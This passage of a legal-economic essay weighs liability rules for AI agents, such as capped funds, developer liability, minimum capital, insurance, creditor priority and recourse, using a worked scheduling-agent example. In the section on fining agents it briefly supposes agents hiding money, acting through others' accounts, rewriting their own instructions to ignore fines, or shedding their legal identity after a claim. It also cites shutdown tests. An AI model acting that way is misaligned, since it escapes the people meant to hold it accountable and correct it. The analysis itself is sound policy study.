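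These are good reasons to create a fund, but not to cap what a careless, solvent firm owes, since the fund can pay victims quickly and leave them free to claim the rest from the firm. Supporters of a cap have to argue that firms would otherwise leave useful agents unused, or that the law can't get money into the fund without offering owners something in return.

### How a cap for deployers reaches developers

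A cap on what deployers owe can weaken a developer's incentives even if the developer was never liable. Suppose fifty distributors rent the same scheduling agent. Its developer could build in an automatic check for £4 million a year. Fifty human checks would work equally well but cost £5 million.

If every distributor is strictly liable for all the damage, each would pay up to £100,000 a year more for the safer agent, because its own check would cost that much. The developer could collect up to £5 million in total, so the automatic check is worth building. If each distributor can lose no more than a £2 million fund, the safer agent is worth only £60,000 to each. Together they would pay £3 million, which is too little for the developer to include the check.

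This works through prices, so it also depends on customers being able to tell which agent is safer. If they can't, making deployers liable will do little to improve the agent, and the developer needs to be liable too.

The law could make the deployer liable when it was careless, and the developer liable, without proof of fault, when the deployer was careful. The distributors would still check deliveries, because a careful distributor would owe nothing. The developer would pay for the fires that happened despite this care, which with fifty careful distributors would cost £5 million a year on average. That would give it a strong reason to look for failures that no customer could have caught. The developer would pass some of this cost on in its price, so firms would stop using the agent for jobs that were not worth the risk.

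Unlike the EU's product rules, the divided rule would apply even if nobody could have discovered the defect. But victims would recover only if they could find the developer and the developer could pay, so the rule would do little for someone harmed by a model that a hobbyist had altered and given away. A court would also have to decide whether the deployer was careful, so the rule would not end arguments over fault.

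### Would losing money deter the agent itself?

If an agent avoided harm to protect its own fund, it might matter less that its owner had little to lose. Cowen and Pearson examine this possibility for agents that nobody can trace to an accountable person. They think the agent must have a lasting identity, a strong need for money, and assets that a court can reach.

The "incidence problem" is that the agent that loses the money may not be the one that made the decision. Each decision comes from a combination of model, code and context. A court can empty the scheduling agent's account, but that doesn't change the model's parameters. The next delivery will go out the same way unless someone, in practice the developer or deployer, retrains the model or changes its instructions, or the agent can take the loss into account when it plans.

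If an agent does plan around money, Cowen and Pearson expect the effect of a fine to depend on how well-behaved the agent already is. A fine might stop a mostly well-behaved agent from taking an unsafe shortcut, as the threat of a ticket stops an ordinary driver from speeding. It might also help when an agent meets a situation its training did not cover. They think a fine is unlikely to improve an agent with harmful goals, which could hide its money or act through somebody else's account.

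Another concern is that a fine may turn a prohibition into a price. An agent that would have refused to make a dangerous delivery might accept it if the customer pays £800 extra and the fine is £500. An agent could also rewrite its own instructions to ignore fines, though it would then have less money to pursue its other goals. If agents compete for money, most of it may end up with those that care most about money and least about other things.

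Cowen and Pearson offer an argument without experimental results. Palisade Research's shutdown tests, described earlier, examined how models respond to the threat of being switched off, not whether they would change their behaviour to avoid losing money. Even if a laboratory test showed that they would, the judgment-proof problem would remain. An agent that weighed costs perfectly but could lose only a £2 million fund would skip the £100,000 check for the same reason as the distributor. If the law released the owner from liability because the agent had its own money at stake, it would replace an incentive known to work on firms with one that may not work on software.

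### What each safeguard protects, and what it costs

Regulators could order the distributor to check its deliveries, but they would need to know which precautions are worthwhile. Shavell adds that a firm that obeys safety rules still does not pay for the harm its activity causes. The following safeguards instead try to give firms a reason to find good precautions themselves.

#### Making the fund additional

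An additional fund preserves the incentive of every deployer and developer with assets beyond it. In the example, that incentive is enough to make the solvent distributor pay for the check.

Under this rule, however, owners cannot know in advance the most they could lose. Knowing that limit was the main attraction of a fund for writers such as Pagallo. Some firms will buy more insurance, and some will decide not to use an agent that would have done more good than harm. The rule also does not solve the problem of firms that own little besides the fund.

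#### Minimum capital

The law can require a larger fund for those firms. The fund protects the incentive to take care once it passes the threshold, which is £3.33 million in the example. It also discourages some uses of agents that are not worth their risk, though a fund smaller than the possible harm can't discourage all of them.

Requiring £3.4 million would exclude some firms whose use of the agent would be worthwhile. Suppose a start-up with £500,000 could save £250,000 a year by using the scheduling agent. The savings would more than cover the £100,000 check and the £100,000 of harm it should still expect to cause each year, but the firm could not put up £3.4 million. For this reason, Shavell concludes that the best minimum is always lower than the full harm a firm could cause. Cowen and Pearson add that a very high requirement may push activity to places with weaker rules.

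Shavell thinks such requirements tend to do more harm than good when a firm endangers only its own customers, because customers can consider the risk before they buy. That is a reason to base the minimum on possible accidents to strangers. The law also has to count all of an owner's agents together, or the owner can divide the business as the taxi companies did.

#### Compulsory insurance with direct claims

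Insurance would let the start-up enter the market, because it could pay a premium but could not fund a £10 million loss. If the insurer can see whether somebody checks the deliveries, a fair premium for the full £10 million is £400,000 a year without the check and £100,000 with it. The start-up then has the same reason to be careful as a firm that could pay for the whole fire. If victims can claim directly from the insurer, as the rules for oil tankers allow, they can still be paid when the start-up goes bankrupt.

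Shavell finds that compulsory insurance does better than minimum capital when insurers can observe care, but may do worse when they cannot. A strictly liable distributor with £4 million and no insurance would pay for the check to protect its own money. If an insurer covers the whole loss from the fire and can't see whether the distributor did the check, the premium is the same either way, and the distributor has no reason to pay for it.

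An insurer can inspect an agent's permissions, approval records and logs more easily than it can judge how well a developer trained the model. Where it can't judge, it can make the policyholder pay the first part of each loss. In the example, the policyholder's part would have to exceed £3.33 million, and some firms would again lack the money to pay it. Premiums also have to reflect past accidents. Cowen and Pearson warn that an agent might abandon its legal identity after a claim and return with a clean record, so the insurer should also keep the record under the owner's name.

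#### Paying victims first

Borrowing can make a company judgment-proof even when it looks well funded. Suppose the distributor has £4 million of assets, but its owners have borrowed £3 million against them and paid themselves the money. If the bank is repaid before the victims of a fire, a fire costs the owners only the remaining £1 million. The check would then save them £30,000 a year, which is less than it costs, so they skip it.

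If victims are paid before the bank, as collision victims are in maritime law, the bank can lose its £3 million too. The check then reduces the bank's expected loss by £90,000 a year. A bank that can see whether the distributor makes the check should charge about that much less interest in return for it, or refuse to lend without it. Adding the owners' £30,000 makes the check worth £120,000, so the distributor pays for it.

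Priority thus protects lenders' incentive to monitor and stops owners from using debt to escape liability. But it makes borrowing more expensive, including for careful firms whose banks can't observe their care. It also leaves less for suppliers, who would share the same assets. Priority adds no money, so it can't help if the company has spent everything before the accident.

#### Losing the cap

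If lawmakers do cap liability, they can remove the cap for owners who knew of a danger or controlled the agent that caused the harm. Roman masters and American shipowners could lose their limits in similar ways. In the example, a distributor that knew about the fire risk and did nothing would face the full £10 million, so it would pay for the check.

As in American shipping law, the test has to cover what the owner should have found out. After *Bestfoods*, a parent company could avoid clean-up costs by staying out of the daily running of a subsidiary's plant. A similar test of actual control for AI would reward deployers for leaving their agents unsupervised. It would be better to ask whether the owner could have controlled the agent, though this would also make some owners liable who had good reason to leave the task to somebody else. Liability that ends when a company is registered, like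 the promoter's in Argentina's draft law, gives nobody a reason to supervise the agent afterwards.

Keating proposed that a shareholder who took part in running a business that served the public should be personally liable if its capital could not cover liabilities that were certain to arise. The shareholder would not be liable if the business could not afford more insurance, or if bad times or an unexpected claim had used up funds that were once adequate. This would discourage owners from dividing a profitable business into companies with little capital. But courts would decide only after an accident how much capital was enough, and both sides would spend heavily on arguing about it.

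#### Recourse against developers

If the distributor's fund pays £2 million for a fire that the developer could have prevented, a claim against the developer protects the developer's incentive to fix the agent and refills the fund for the next victim.

Recourse requires a second dispute, in which the developer holds most of the evidence. The developer's standard terms may also exclude such claims, and a small deployer has little power to negotiate. The law could forbid those exclusions where the claim is to recover compensation paid to an injured stranger. Developers would then charge more, and some might stop serving firms that use agents for dangerous work. The victim should not have to wait for the second dispute, so the fund should pay before it pursues the developer. If the fund is too small, the victim also needs a direct claim against the developer for the rest.
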